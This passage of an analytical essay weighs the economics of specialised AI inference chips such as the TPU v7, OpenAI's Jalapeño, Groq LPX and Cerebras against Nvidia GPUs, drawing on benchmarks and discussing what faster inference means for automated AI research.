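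Memory supply would also be a problem. The 10,000 chips in the scenario would contain as much HBM as about 620,000 GB300 GPUs. Dean expected each chip to cost $400,000 to manufacture, mostly for memory, so the 2026 increases in memory prices have probably made the forecast too optimistic.

### Speed and number of copies

A customer who wants a million documents summarised cares about total output, which is highest at the slow setting. But researchers often need the result of one step before they can choose the next. Making every copy of the model twice as fast halves the time for a chain of such steps, while doubling the number of copies helps only if the work divides into separate parts.

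*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025) mentions a harsh penalty for parallel work, in which research output grows as the number of workers raised to the power 0.4. Having fifty times as many workers would then increase output only as much as making the original workers five times faster. The table applies this penalty to 1,000 of Dean's imagined chips, using his cache sizes and assuming no communication delays.

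| Chips sharing one set of weights | Copies | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, total | Research labour (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million | 1.0 |
| 4 | 75,000 | 230 | 17.3 million | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 960 | 9.6 million | 4.7 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.4 million | 2.6 |

In the third row, the company gets half as many tokens as in the first but nearly five times as much research labour. If the penalty's exponent were above about 0.56 instead of 0.4, the 440,000 slow copies would do more research than the 1,000 fast ones. Nobody has measured the exponent for AI researchers, who can share code and context more easily than people can but also tend to have the same ideas.

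Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard models of automated research leave out the limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. They assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. In his model, this limit depends on tools for dividing and combining the researchers' work. If those tools improve too slowly, automating research raises the rate of progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

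Price per token doesn't measure the value of speed, so judging a fast inference chip by its cost savings could understate its effect on automated research. If automated researchers that run faster find better algorithms sooner, the more capable systems that follow them will arrive earlier. The chip would then shorten takeoff, even if it came too late to change when the first automated researcher arrived.

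*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* tries to estimate the size of this effect by comparing an ordinary AI company with one that has the same total compute but a fifth as many researchers, all of median quality, and a fiftieth of the time. If the slower company would make at most a tenth as much progress, then having more, better and faster researchers should speed up progress by a similar factor. The post's best guess is that 200,000 copies of the best human researchers, each running 50 times as fast, would speed up algorithmic progress about 20-fold. One commenter thought 10-fold more likely because large projects are hard to manage. Both figures are intuitive guesses that assume the compute available for experiments stays the same.

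### When experiments hold research back

Most ideas in AI research need testing, and tests use compute. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* draws the extreme conclusion that, if experiments are the bottleneck, an AI whose ideas are only as good as those of the best human researcher might not be worth running at all, because every chip it uses is taken from an experiment.

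Dean accepts a milder version of this view. The leading company in his forecast never spends more than about 6% of its compute on running AI researchers, because it has plenty of research labour but too little compute for experiments. The share for experiments rises from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027. The small share spent on running researchers weakens the case that the inference chip affects later milestones. Matching the bandwidth of 10,000 of his inference chips would take 375,000 R200 Ultras, which would cost $37.5 billion instead of $6 billion. But a company with more AI researchers than it can use would probably run fewer of them rather than give up experiments to pay for GPUs.

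How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace another. It is zero when the two are useful only in fixed proportions, so extra thinking adds nothing without more experiments. If the two inputs have equal weight and the elasticity is 0.5, for example, research output is the harmonic mean of thinking and experiments. Six times as much thinking would then multiply output by 1.7, and unlimited thinking could only double it.

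*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity from data on AI companies' research compute and wages. In the baseline model, the inputs substitute for each other easily, but when Whitfill and Wu allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, the estimate fell to about zero. The two results support opposite conclusions about inference chips, and the data are too limited to show which is right. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) avoids choosing between them by treating inference, experiments and training as separate inputs, any of which could run short.

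The second estimate matches a worry raised in the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*. Some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, and small experiments might never have led to today's reasoning models. If researchers learn mainly from experiments near the frontier, more thinking can't replace those experiments. The post's author replied that a company could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments close to that size. The author estimated that choosing a training run of 10²⁵ operations would reduce training compute about a thousandfold, a loss equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. That could be worthwhile if automated research were fast enough.

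Waiting for experiments also limits the value of speed. If a project spends half its time on thinking and coding and half on waiting for results, researchers who think 50 times as fast finish it only about twice as fast. Trammell notes that faster chips can shorten the experiments too, since each consists partly of computations that must run in order. But ordinary training experiments would need faster training chips. An inference chip shortens the wait only when the experiment itself generates text, as in reinforcement learning rollouts.

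### Which uses become affordable

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI's hardware could do the work of about 7 million people, counting only tasks that its models could already perform. The estimate starts from roughly 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinks the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in a working day, which would imply 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed 100,000 to a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 million and 24 million.

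Combining the methods gave a range of 400,000 to 300 million. A sixfold improvement in inference would raise the central estimate to 42 million, well within that range. The larger number would matter a great deal to employers in the affected occupations but less to the whole economy, because the world has billions of workers.

Cost no longer prevents employers from using AI for many tasks. Epoch AI estimated that an hour-long software task costs $1 to $10 with GPT-5 and $50 to $100 with a software engineer. Cutting the AI's cost from $5 to less than $1 makes little difference to an employer who already saves $45. Such a cut matters more for work that nobody would pay a person to do, or that uses far more tokens than a person would need. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) lists bulk document processing, real-time translation and continuous code generation as uses that earlier price cuts made viable,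 though it doesn't measure how much each grew.

Long tasks depend more on reliability. *Agent economics*, a forum post of February 2026 that its author later revised, argues that an agent's cost per success rises exponentially with the length of the task, while a person's cost rises in proportion. In a simple version, the agent's chance of success halves every time the task grows by a fixed length, called its half-life. The agent is then cheaper than a person for tasks shorter than:

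*half-life × log₂(human hourly cost ÷ agent hourly cost)*

If a person costs $50 an hour and an agent costs $5, the limit on task length is 3.3 half-lives. Making inference six times cheaper extends it to 5.9, but only one attempt in sixty succeeds at that length, so someone would need a cheap way to recognise the successful one. Doubling the half-life, which requires a better model, would extend the limit to 6.6 of the original half-lives without lowering the success rate at the limit.

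### Whether cheaper tokens raise total spending

The elasticity of demand is the percentage increase in the quantity bought for each 1% fall in price. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) gives the standard condition that total spending rises as the price falls only if the elasticity is above one. If the price of tokens falls by two-thirds and the elasticity is 1.5, customers buy 5.2 times as many tokens and spend 73% more. At an elasticity of 0.5, they buy 1.7 times as many and spend 42% less.

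Several recent papers predict the first outcome, which they call the Jevons effect after a nineteenth-century argument that using a resource more efficiently increases its total consumption. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) suggests that when tokens become cheaper, developers build agents that use more of them per job, by checking their own work or dividing it among several models. Demand for tokens then grows faster than it would if each job used a fixed number.

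The available evidence is less clear. *State of AI* (2026) examined 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and found demand inelastic overall. Some very cheap, fast models attracted so much extra use that total consumption rose sharply, but other models priced near zero attracted little. The data mostly compare models that differ in both price and ability, so they can't show what would happen if a new chip made every model cheaper at once. OpenRouter's users also may not be typical.

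A cheaper chip might not lower prices for some time. While hardware is scarce, a provider can sell everything it produces at the current price and keep the saving. Customers benefit when supply catches up with demand or competitors have the same chips and spare capacity.

Either response from customers could also affect when more advanced models arrive. If demand is elastic, providers earn more revenue and can spend some of it on training. If demand is inelastic, they need less hardware for serving. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, a chip that tripled output per dollar would free 42% of the money spent on serving. A company could spend that money on training and experiments, or shift GPUs to that work as inference chips took over serving.

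## How much specialised designs save when measured

Several earlier examples assumed chips that make inference three or six times cheaper, but independent tests have found smaller savings. In the best published comparison of cost, Google's TPU v7 produces between 1.2 and 2 times as many tokens per dollar as Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at the same precision. When the GPUs use 4-bit arithmetic, they produce more tokens per dollar than the TPU. Companies claim far larger gains for some chips, but they often compare how fast one user receives text rather than what the text costs to produce.

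### Systolic arrays and low precision

Google builds its TPUs around systolic arrays, which are grids of cells that each multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The chip loads a block of weights into the grid and keeps it there while inputs enter at one edge and move from cell to cell. The running totals move through the grid at right angles to the inputs. The TPU v7's grid has 256 cells on each side (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026, *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*), so it can do 65,536 multiplications every clock cycle. The chip fetches each input once and uses it in 256 multiplications, which saves the energy of fetching it again.

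GPUs also have matrix circuits, but theirs work on smaller blocks. A large grid is partly wasted when a model's matrices don't fill it. Llama 3 8B has attention heads 128 numbers wide, so during attention at least half of the TPU's cells multiply by zero. Heads 64 numbers wide, as in OpenAI's gpt-oss, leave three-quarters of the grid idle. The TPU can therefore lose much of its advantage on a model designed with GPUs in mind.

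Low precision saves circuitry and memory reads, but it is not exclusive to specialised chips. Blackwell GPUs have 4-bit circuits and the TPU v7 does not, though Google has added them to the TPU 8i. The 8i also has 384 megabytes of SRAM, three times as much as its predecessor, and a network in which messages between about a thousand chips cross at most 7 links instead of 16. This reduces waiting during decode, when chips exchange many small messages.

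Amazon's Trainium, Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA also combine dedicated matrix units with low precision. Microsoft claimed in January 2026 that its Maia 200 delivered 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware it then had. However, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) write in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that Microsoft's and Meta's programmes have failed to become established despite starting long before OpenAI's.

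### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI designed its first chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom. It keeps the HBM and the systolic array but has more memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic capacity than Nvidia's Rubin GPU. Jalapeño's processor can do 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second and read 15.4 terabytes a second from memory, or about 870 operations per byte. Rubin has two processors of similar size that share 19.2 terabytes a second, and it can do about 1,820 operations per byte. By Erdil's formula for short inputs, Jalapeño would need around 220 users to keep its arithmetic units busy, while Rubin would need around 460.

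Arithmetic units that sit idle during decode still take up silicon and use some power. OpenAI rates Jalapeño at 700 watts, or 22 gigabytes a second of bandwidth per watt, compared with 8 to 11 for Rubin, depending on its power setting. Each group of cores in Jalapeño also has its own slice of HBM, so most reads travel a short distance, and the chip's array can process small matrices with little padding.

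OpenAI runs prefill and decode on the same Jalapeño chips instead of using a different design for each. Shan and colleagues say this is because the mix of work changes from hour to hour and year to year, so if there were two pools of chips, one would often sit idle.

OpenAI sent the Jalapeño design to the factory in November 2025 and published test results the following August. In *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), OpenAI promises deployment by the end of 2026, but Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that this will cover only a limited number of systems. Shan and colleagues expect production to increase during 2027, with most of the chips arriving towards the end of the year. Jalapeño is fully specialised for inference, since it cannot train models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Jalapeno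 chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed*.

### Groq and Cerebras

Groq's chips avoid HBM by keeping weights in SRAM. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired many of its staff. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) values the deal at $20 billion or more. By August 2026 Nvidia-branded racks called Groq 3 LPX were in full production. Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents* names Nebius, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI as the first customers.

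Each LPX rack has 256 chips with half a gigabyte of SRAM apiece. Splitting a model across so many chips requires many small messages, and the delay before a small message is sent can be longer than the transfer itself. Groq's compiler schedules every calculation and transfer in advance, down to the clock cycle, whereas an ordinary network has to choose routes and resolve conflicts while the program runs. According to NVIDIA, this lets a chip send a 320-byte piece of its result as soon as that piece is ready, without checking whether the receiver is free.

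The rack's 128 gigabytes can't hold the largest models. A model with 2 trillion weights would fill eight racks at 4 bits per weight, not counting KV caches. Nvidia therefore pairs LPX with its Rubin GPUs. The GPUs can handle prefill and leave decode to the Groq chips. Alternatively, the GPUs can store the KV caches and compute attention while the Groq chips compute the rest of each layer. Groq chips can also run the draft model for speculative decoding.

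Cerebras avoids most messages between chips by leaving the wafer uncut, so data can move across it without leaving the silicon. Half the area of its WSE-3 wafer is SRAM. The link to other wafers is slow, at 150 gigabytes a second in the CS-3, the system built around the WSE-3. Cerebras therefore gives each wafer some of the model's layers, so that only a small result has to pass to the next wafer.

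In August 2026 Cerebras announced the CS-4, which runs the same wafer as the CS-3 at twice the clock speed. Bandwidth doubles to about 43,000 terabytes a second, while memory stays at 44 gigabytes. Power per wafer nearly doubles, so Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, expect at best a slight gain in performance per watt. They estimate that a CS-4 can give each user nearly 4,000 tokens a second on frontier models, twice the CS-3's speed. Blackwell GPUs serving a reasonable number of users realistically give each one about 100 tokens a second.

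OpenAI is Cerebras's main customer. Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* describes a $20 billion agreement with OpenAI for 750 megawatts of capacity, and a separate arrangement in which Amazon runs prefill on Trainium3 and decode on Cerebras's CS-3.

### What SRAM costs

SRAM makes bandwidth cheap and capacity expensive, as the prices in Dean's 2025 forecast show. Newer estimates are more favourable to the wafer. Xie and colleagues calculate that serving DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion weights, takes at least 20 wafers, or about 40 to handle 256 requests at once. They put the investment at over $20 million, which implies at least $1 million per wafer if it covers the 20-wafer system, or at least $500,000 if it covers the 40-wafer one. SemiAnalysis estimates that the parts for a CS-3 and its companion memory server cost about $450,000, so the lower figure would leave Cerebras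 little profit.

| Hardware | Price | Memory bandwidth | Memory | Price per TB/s | Price per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSE-3, Dean's 2025 price | $2–3 million | 21,000 TB/s | 44 GB | $95–143 | $45,000–68,000 |
| WSE-3 in a CS-4, 2026 estimate | $0.5–1 million | 43,000 TB/s | 44 GB | $12–23 | $11,000–23,000 |
| Nvidia R200 Ultra, Dean's projection | $100,000 | 19.2 TB/s | 768 GB | $5,200 | $130 |
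| Nvidia B300, Epoch AI's price | $43,000 | 8 TB/s | 288 GB | $5,400 | $149 |

At these prices, SRAM becomes cheaper above a certain read speed. If a system must read each gigabyte it stores *r* times a second, the bandwidth for one gigabyte costs about $5.40 × *r* with B300s. With the CS-4, a gigabyte costs $11,000 to $23,000 and comes with more bandwidth than the system needs. The two costs are equal when *r* is between about 2,100 and 4,200. At Dean's prices, they were equal when *r* was between 8,700 and 13,100.

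A model without mixture-of-experts layers reads all its weights once per decode step, so *r* is the number of steps per second. HBM is therefore the cheaper way to hold such a model at ordinary speeds, and SRAM becomes cheaper only when each user needs more than about 2,000 steps per second. GPUs can't reach that speed with a large model at any price, because communication between them takes too long.

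So the main advantage of the SRAM chips is speed, and some customers pay a lot for it. Anthropic charged six times its normal price for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that was 2.5 times as fast. Xie and colleagues report that 80% of SemiAnalysis's AI spending in April 2026 went on that version, even though its speed advantage later shrank to about 1.75 times. A provider can earn more per token from such customers, but its cost of producing each token doesn't fall.

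Long contexts make the lack of capacity worse. Activant's *Speed was a niche, now it's strategic* (2026), an investor's paper, says roughly half of all requests from coding agents exceed the longest context Cerebras supports. Cerebras's advertised arithmetic speed is misleading. The company quotes 125 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, which assumes the chip can skip seven of every eight operations because they involve zeros. Without that assumption the figure is 15.6 quadrillion, which per unit of silicon area is about a seventh of Rubin's speed. Part of the difference comes from the wafer's older manufacturing process.

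Ma and Patterson argued in January 2026 that inference hardware lacks memory and fast connections rather than arithmetic. They propose high-bandwidth flash, which would stack flash chips as HBM stacks DRAM and could hold ten times as much at a similar bandwidth. Flash is slow to respond and wears out when rewritten often, so it would suit weights better than a KV cache that changes with every token. They also recommend moving processing closer to memory, stacking memory and logic vertically, and reducing the delay in messages between chips. Designers have made visible progress on the delays with the TPU 8i's flatter network and Groq's advance scheduling. Buyers of the chips described so far must still choose between HBM's capacity and SRAM's speed.

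### Chips for one architecture or one model

Etched, a startup, designs chips that run only transformers. A GPU needs circuits to fetch and schedule instructions for many kinds of program. Etched removes much of this circuitry and uses the space for very large systolic arrays. That should help when arithmetic is the limit, as in prefill and in decode with a great many users. It does little for ordinary decode, since the chip still has to read the same weights and caches. Shan and colleagues add that arrays of this size need large batches or matrices that divide evenly into array-sized blocks.

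In 2024 Etched claimed that a server with eight of its chips could run Llama 3 70B at 500,000 tokens a second, the same rate as 160 H100s. No independent test seems to have confirmed this. The H100 is also now a weak baseline, as the Blackwell results below show.

Taalas goes further and makes hardwired chips, which save the time and energy of reading weights but still need memory for the KV cache. In February 2026 Taalas claimed about 17,000 tokens a second per user on Llama 3.1 8B. It had compressed the weights to a mix of 3 and 6 bits, and acknowledged that this reduced output quality.

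A chip close to the largest size factories can print holds those 8 billion weights. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 such chips, and the owner would have to replace them all to change the model. This rules out the design for reinforcement learning rollouts, because training changes the weights continually. The design could suit a small model that a company expects to run unchanged for years.

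### The TPU against Blackwell

The most useful public benchmark for comparing these chips is SemiAnalysis's InferenceX. It records a system's total output at many different speeds per user, so readers can compare chips that serve each user at the same speed. *About InferenceX* says the scripts and logs behind the dashboard's results are public. The benchmark covers Nvidia and AMD GPUs, the TPU v7 and Jalapeño, but lists no results for Cerebras, Groq, Trainium, Maia, MTIA, Etched or Taalas. MLPerf, an older benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, collects results from companies that choose to take part and doesn't report what their systems cost.

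Ibarra and colleagues published the first independent results for the TPU v7 in September 2026. They ran Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, at 8-bit precision, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The tests used neither speculative decoding nor separate pools of chips for prefill and decode. The costs below are per million tokens, input and output combined. Those at 20 tokens a second are calculated from the hourly costs and ratios they give.

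| Speed per user | Measure | TPU v7 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens/s | Tokens per second per chip | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| 20 tokens/s | Cost per million tokens | $0.036 | $0.054 | $0.070 |
| 100 tokens/s | Cost per million tokens | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |

At the slower speed, a TPU does only 5% more work than either GPU. Nearly all of its advantage comes from its lower hourly price, and part of that price difference is the supplier's margin discussed earlier. If Google uses its own TPUs, at a cost of $1.03 an hour, it gets 77% more tokens per dollar than from a B200 and 130% more than from a B300. TPU users also wait longer for the first token, 5.4 seconds on average compared with 3.8 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300.

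TPUs lose their cost lead in some settings. Nvidia's GPUs are cheaper when they run at 4 bits, with some loss of quality. At middling response times, a GB300 rack that separates prefill from decode delivers about 30% more output per dollar than TPUs that don't. Ibarra and colleagues expect Google to close this gap once its software for outside customers supports the same techniques, as its internal software already does.

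Google's engineers also tuned this one model extensively. A new layout for the KV cache doubled the number of cache pages that fit in memory and raised throughput by 16.5% at one setting. A customer running an unusual model on TPUs may not get comparable results at first.

An earlier test instead found Nvidia's chips cheaper to use than Google's. AIgazine's *NVIDIA widens 5x cost advantage as new benchmarks show lead* reports that Artificial Analysis found that running Llama 3.3 70B at 30 tokens a second per user cost $1.06 per million tokens on H100s and $5.13 on the TPU v6e. This is a second-hand account of an older TPU. But both this result and SemiAnalysis's could be right, because Artificial Analysis used rental prices, whereas SemiAnalysis estimated the cost of owning the hardware, and a cloud company can charge enough rent for a cheap chip to cancel the customer's savings.

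Anthropic uses its TPUs mainly for training, so the best independent evidence of a saving on inference comes from a chip that does both training and inference.

### Jalapeño's results

OpenAI itself ran InferenceX on Jalapeño, while SemiAnalysis staff watched the runs in OpenAI's laboratory. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the chip's answers to a set of mathematics problems were as accurate as those from Nvidia's chips. But OpenAI supplied all the performance numbers, which makes them weaker evidence than an independent measurement, though still stronger than an ordinary company claim.

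The table shows the highest throughput of each system, again with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5 ran at 4-bit precision. Energy per token is the chip's rated power divided by its throughput, counting both input and output tokens.

| Model | GPU for comparison | Energy per token, Jalapeño | Energy per token, GPU | Output per watt, relative to GPU | Output per chip, relative to GPU |
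|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 0.012 J | 0.022 J | 1.9 | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek R1 670B | GB300 | 0.051 J | 0.085 J | 1.7 | 0.83 |
| Kimi K2.5 1T | GB300 | 0.055 J | 0.084 J | 1.5 | 0.77 |

TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* accuses OpenAI of some cherry-picking for reporting performance per kilowatt instead of per chip. On the two larger models, one Jalapeño does produce less output than one GB300. Per-watt figures are still the right ones for a company short of electricity, as Shan and colleagues say OpenAI is, but they are of little use to one short of HBM or money.

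Blackwell is also the wrong chip to compare with Jalapeño, since Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems will reach customers in volume before Jalapeño does. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) report that early Vera Rubin samples running DeepSeek R1 delivered 5.4 times as much throughput per megawatt as the GB200 and 5 times as much per dollar. Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt than those samples and almost the same number per dollar.

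Jalapeño achieved this without speculative decoding, which the Vera Rubin samples used. Shan and colleagues expect that adding it would reduce Jalapeño's cost per token, since the technique generally does so by a factor of three to five. That seems optimistic for a busy system, because speculative decoding uses idle arithmetic units, and a chip serving many users at once has fewer of them. Nvidia's software for Rubin will also improve. For now, Jalapeño's measured cost saving over the GPU it will compete with is close to zero.

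### Groq's speed record

In August 2026 Artificial Analysis tested an LPX rack in one of Nvidia's data centres. Running Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion weights, the rack produced a median of 3,431 tokens a second with 100,000 tokens of context. With 10,000 tokens the speed was almost the same, at 3,382. Nvidia says this is four times as fast as the nearest alternative, which, according to ServeTheHome, appears to be a Cerebras CS-3.

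The LPX result is an independent measurement of speed with a long context, and it shows that SRAM can work for more than short questions. It doesn't include cost or energy per token. *Testing inference at all system scales* describes Artificial Analysis' benchmarks of data-centre hardware on cost and power, but the LPX result comes from its test of serving speed.

The rack's total output suggests that this speed takes a lot of hardware per user. ServeTheHome reports 11,000 tokens a second from Nvidia's presentation at the Hot Chips conference. If that is the total for all users, a rack can serve about three at full speed. The bandwidth bound allows a single Rubin GPU around 7,000 tokens a second in total with Llama 3 70B, a model more than twice the size. That figure holds only for short contexts and at 70 tokens a second per user.

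For larger models, Nvidia offers only its own figures. It claims up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt when LPX racks are used alongside Rubin GPUs on models with a trillion parameters.

### How headline ratios mislead

The largest ratios usually come from comparing two chips at a speed one of them can barely reach. OpenAI reports that Jalapeño, running DeepSeek R1, produces 104 times the GB300's output per kilowatt at 169 tokens a second per user, the fastest the GB300 could go in the test. At that speed the GPUs lose almost all the benefit of batching, and their output falls to 1% of its peak. Jalapeño can still batch many users because its limit is 700 tokens a second. An operator who needs 169 tokens a second would save a great deal, but one who can accept slower service would get 1.7 times the output per kilowatt.

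Comparing a new chip with an old GPU also makes its savings look larger. On Qwen3.5, Quilici and colleagues found that a B300 running at 4 bits had twelve times the performance per dollar of an H100. A startup could therefore truthfully advertise a tenfold saving over the H100 even if its chip were a worse buy than the B300, Nvidia's current chip. Part of the twelvefold gain comes from lower precision, so not all of it is a gain at equal quality.

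Tests with short contexts understate the demands on memory. In the agentic sessions that Quilici and colleagues replayed with DeepSeek V4 Pro, half of the requests had more than 88,000 tokens of input and a tenth had more than 272,000, compared with 8,000 in the usual test. Longer inputs can make a service impossible to offer. With 8,000 tokens, a B300 can serve DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens a second per user for $1.41 per million tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*. In the agentic test, none of the GPUs with results reached that speed.

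Small models suit SRAM chips in particular. Gemma 4, for example, leaves at least half of an LPX rack free for caches. Compressing a model to very few bits has a similar effect. A fair comparison would first require checking that both chips give equally good answers.

NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims that Vera Rubin delivers up to 30 times as much work per megawatt as the GB300 on the agentic test. NVIDIA calls these preview results, and the 30-fold figure is again for the most favourable speed.

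### The saving by workload

The table gives output per dollar at equal quality, relative to a current GPU. A value of 1.5 means the same money buys 50% more tokens.

| Workload | Output per dollar | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk work with short contexts, about 20 tokens/s per user | 1.5–2.0 | Independent, TPU v7 against Blackwell at 8 bits |
| Chat with short contexts, about 100 tokens/s per user | 1.2–1.5 | Independent, same test |
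| Short contexts where 4-bit precision is good enough | Below 1 for the TPU v7; about 1 for Jalapeño | Independent against Blackwell; OpenAI's numbers against Vera Rubin |
| Large models at several hundred tokens/s per user | Probably well above 1 | OpenAI's figures per watt only |
| Large models above 1,000 tokens/s per user | Undefined | GPUs don't reach this speed |
| Agents with long contexts | Unknown | Published agentic results cover GPUs only |
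| Reinforcement learning rollouts | Perhaps 1–2 | Inferred from bulk work |

For most of today's inference, a savings factor of 1 to 2 is defensible, with 1.5 as a reasonable middle value. A company that designs its own chips and pays no margin to an outside supplier could do slightly better, as Google does, with a 2.3-fold advantage over the B300. These estimates use Blackwell as the baseline, and they will shrink as Vera Rubin replaces it unless custom chips improve as much.

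The estimate for rollouts is the least certain of the numerical estimates. Rollouts resemble bulk work because no customer is waiting, but they generate far more output than the 1,000 tokens in the TPU test, so they depend more on decode. A cost comparison using InferenceX's setting with 1,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens would be a better guide.

There seem to be no independent cost-per-token figures for Cerebras, Groq 3 LPX, Maia, MTIA, Etched or Taalas. The most important gap is in measurements of long agentic sessions, which now make up most inference traffic. SemiAnalysis plans to publish agentic results for the TPU later in 2026, but there are none yet for Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues warn that a system can do well on short requests and worse on long sessions, because long sessions also depend on how it stores, moves and reuses its caches.

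## Whether the saving repeats with each generation of chips

A chip that produces 1.5 times as many tokens per dollar as a GPU could affect a forecast in two ways. If its successors improve only as fast as GPUs do, the advantage is a one-time gain, equal to about a year of the 49% annual growth in performance per dollar. If each generation improves by a further factor of 1.5 relative to GPUs, the growth rate is higher, and the advantage reaches 3.4-fold by the third generation. Most earlier specialised chips fit the first pattern.

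### Separating design from transistors

A new chip usually has a better design and also more and faster transistors, so its speed alone doesn't show which mattered. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, separated the two. From the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs, they built a model of how much performance a chip's transistors make possible, given its manufacturing process, size, clock speed and power limit. They then divided the measured gain by the gain the model predicted:

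*chip specialisation return = total gain ÷ gain from transistors*

If a chip is ten times as fast as its predecessor and its transistors account for a factor of eight, the return is the remaining factor of 1.25, which includes gains from better algorithms and software as well as better circuits.

| Chips | Gain in speed | Gain left after removing transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Video-decoding ASICs | up to 64-fold | below 1 for the fastest chips |
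| GPUs running games, 2011–2017 | 4-fold to 6-fold | 0.95 to 1.44 in five tests |
| Bitcoin-mining ASICs, per unit of area | 510-fold | 1.7 |
| FPGAs running the image model AlexNet | 24-fold | up to 6 |
| FPGAs running the image model VGG-16 | 9-fold | up to 6 |

Bitcoin mining is the clearest case of a level shift. Miners moved from CPUs to GPUs, then to FPGAs (chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure), and then to ASICs. In Fuchs and Wentzlaff's comparison, even the weakest ASIC did about a thousand times as much work per unit of area as the original CPU. Later ASICs improved mainly because they had better transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff call the gain from each new type of hardware a "non-recurring boost".

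SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, briefly explained why the returns diminish. Bitcoin miners compute one fixed function, and there are a limited number of good ways to build it in silicon. Graphics chips improve by running more calculations in parallel, which takes more transistors rather than cleverer design.

Neural networks were the exception, probably because the field was young and researchers were still changing the algorithms. Even there, the fastest designs got their last gains by using more of the chip, and Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected the returns to level off as the field matured. They also assumed that transistors would stop improving at 5 nanometres. TSMC has since moved to 3 and then 2 nanometres, so the limit is further away than they projected.

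A crude version of their calculation can be done for Nvidia's recent chips. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and the B200 has 208 billion, or 2.6 times as many, on closely related manufacturing processes. The B200 does 8-bit arithmetic 2.53 times as fast, so its return is 0.97. Blackwell's large gains in inference therefore didn't come from doing more 8-bit arithmetic per transistor.

### The first TPU and the GPUs that followed

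Google's engineers discussed custom chips as early as 2006 but decided that the few programs that needed them could run almost free on spare capacity. Voice recognition changed their minds in 2013. Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist (and not the Dean who wrote AI 2027's compute forecast), recalled to Google Cloud that the team had estimated Google would need twice as many computers if hundreds of millions of people talked to it for three minutes a day.

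Google set out to build an inference chip with ten times the cost-performance of GPUs, and continued to buy GPUs for training. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that the engineers designed, tested, built and deployed the chip, called the TPU, in 15 months. The paper compares it with Nvidia's K80 GPU and Intel's Haswell CPU on six applications that represented 95% of Google's neural-network inference. Weighted by use, one TPU was 15 times as fast as one of the K80's two processors and 29 times as fast as the CPU. Its speed ranged from no faster than the GPU on one application to 60 times as fast on another. Including the host servers' power, it did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as the GPU.

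The TPU and the K80 both used 28-nanometre transistors, so nearly all of this lead came from design. The TPU multiplied 8-bit integers, which can take a sixth of the energy and area of 16-bit floating-point multiplication. Its control circuits filled only 2% of the chip. It also lost less throughput when it had to respond quickly. In one application with a 7-millisecond limit, the K80 could use only small batches and reached 37% of its maximum throughput, while the TPU reached 80%.

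The Register's *Revealed* (2017) reports that Jouppi compared the improvement to travelling seven years into the future, or about three chip generations. That describes a level shift, a jump ahead along the existing curve. Google also made the comparison itself, and ran the K80 without the faster Boost mode.

Nvidia then adopted similar ideas. Its V100 GPU of 2017 included matrix units, and later generations added 8-bit and 4-bit formats to them. In the 2026 tests of Qwen3.5, the TPU v7 did only 5% more work per chip than Blackwell GPUs at 8 bits. The workloads differ, but the TPU's earlier lead of about fifteenfold per processor had almost disappeared.

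Nvidia took several generations to adopt ideas that Google had used in a single chip, so those ideas raised GPU performance for years. A one-time gain that arrives in stages can look like faster growth in a trend line. The first TPU also had an easily fixed fault of a kind that is less common in mature designs. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that giving it the K80's type of memory would have roughly tripled its speed.

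### Limits on precision and SRAM

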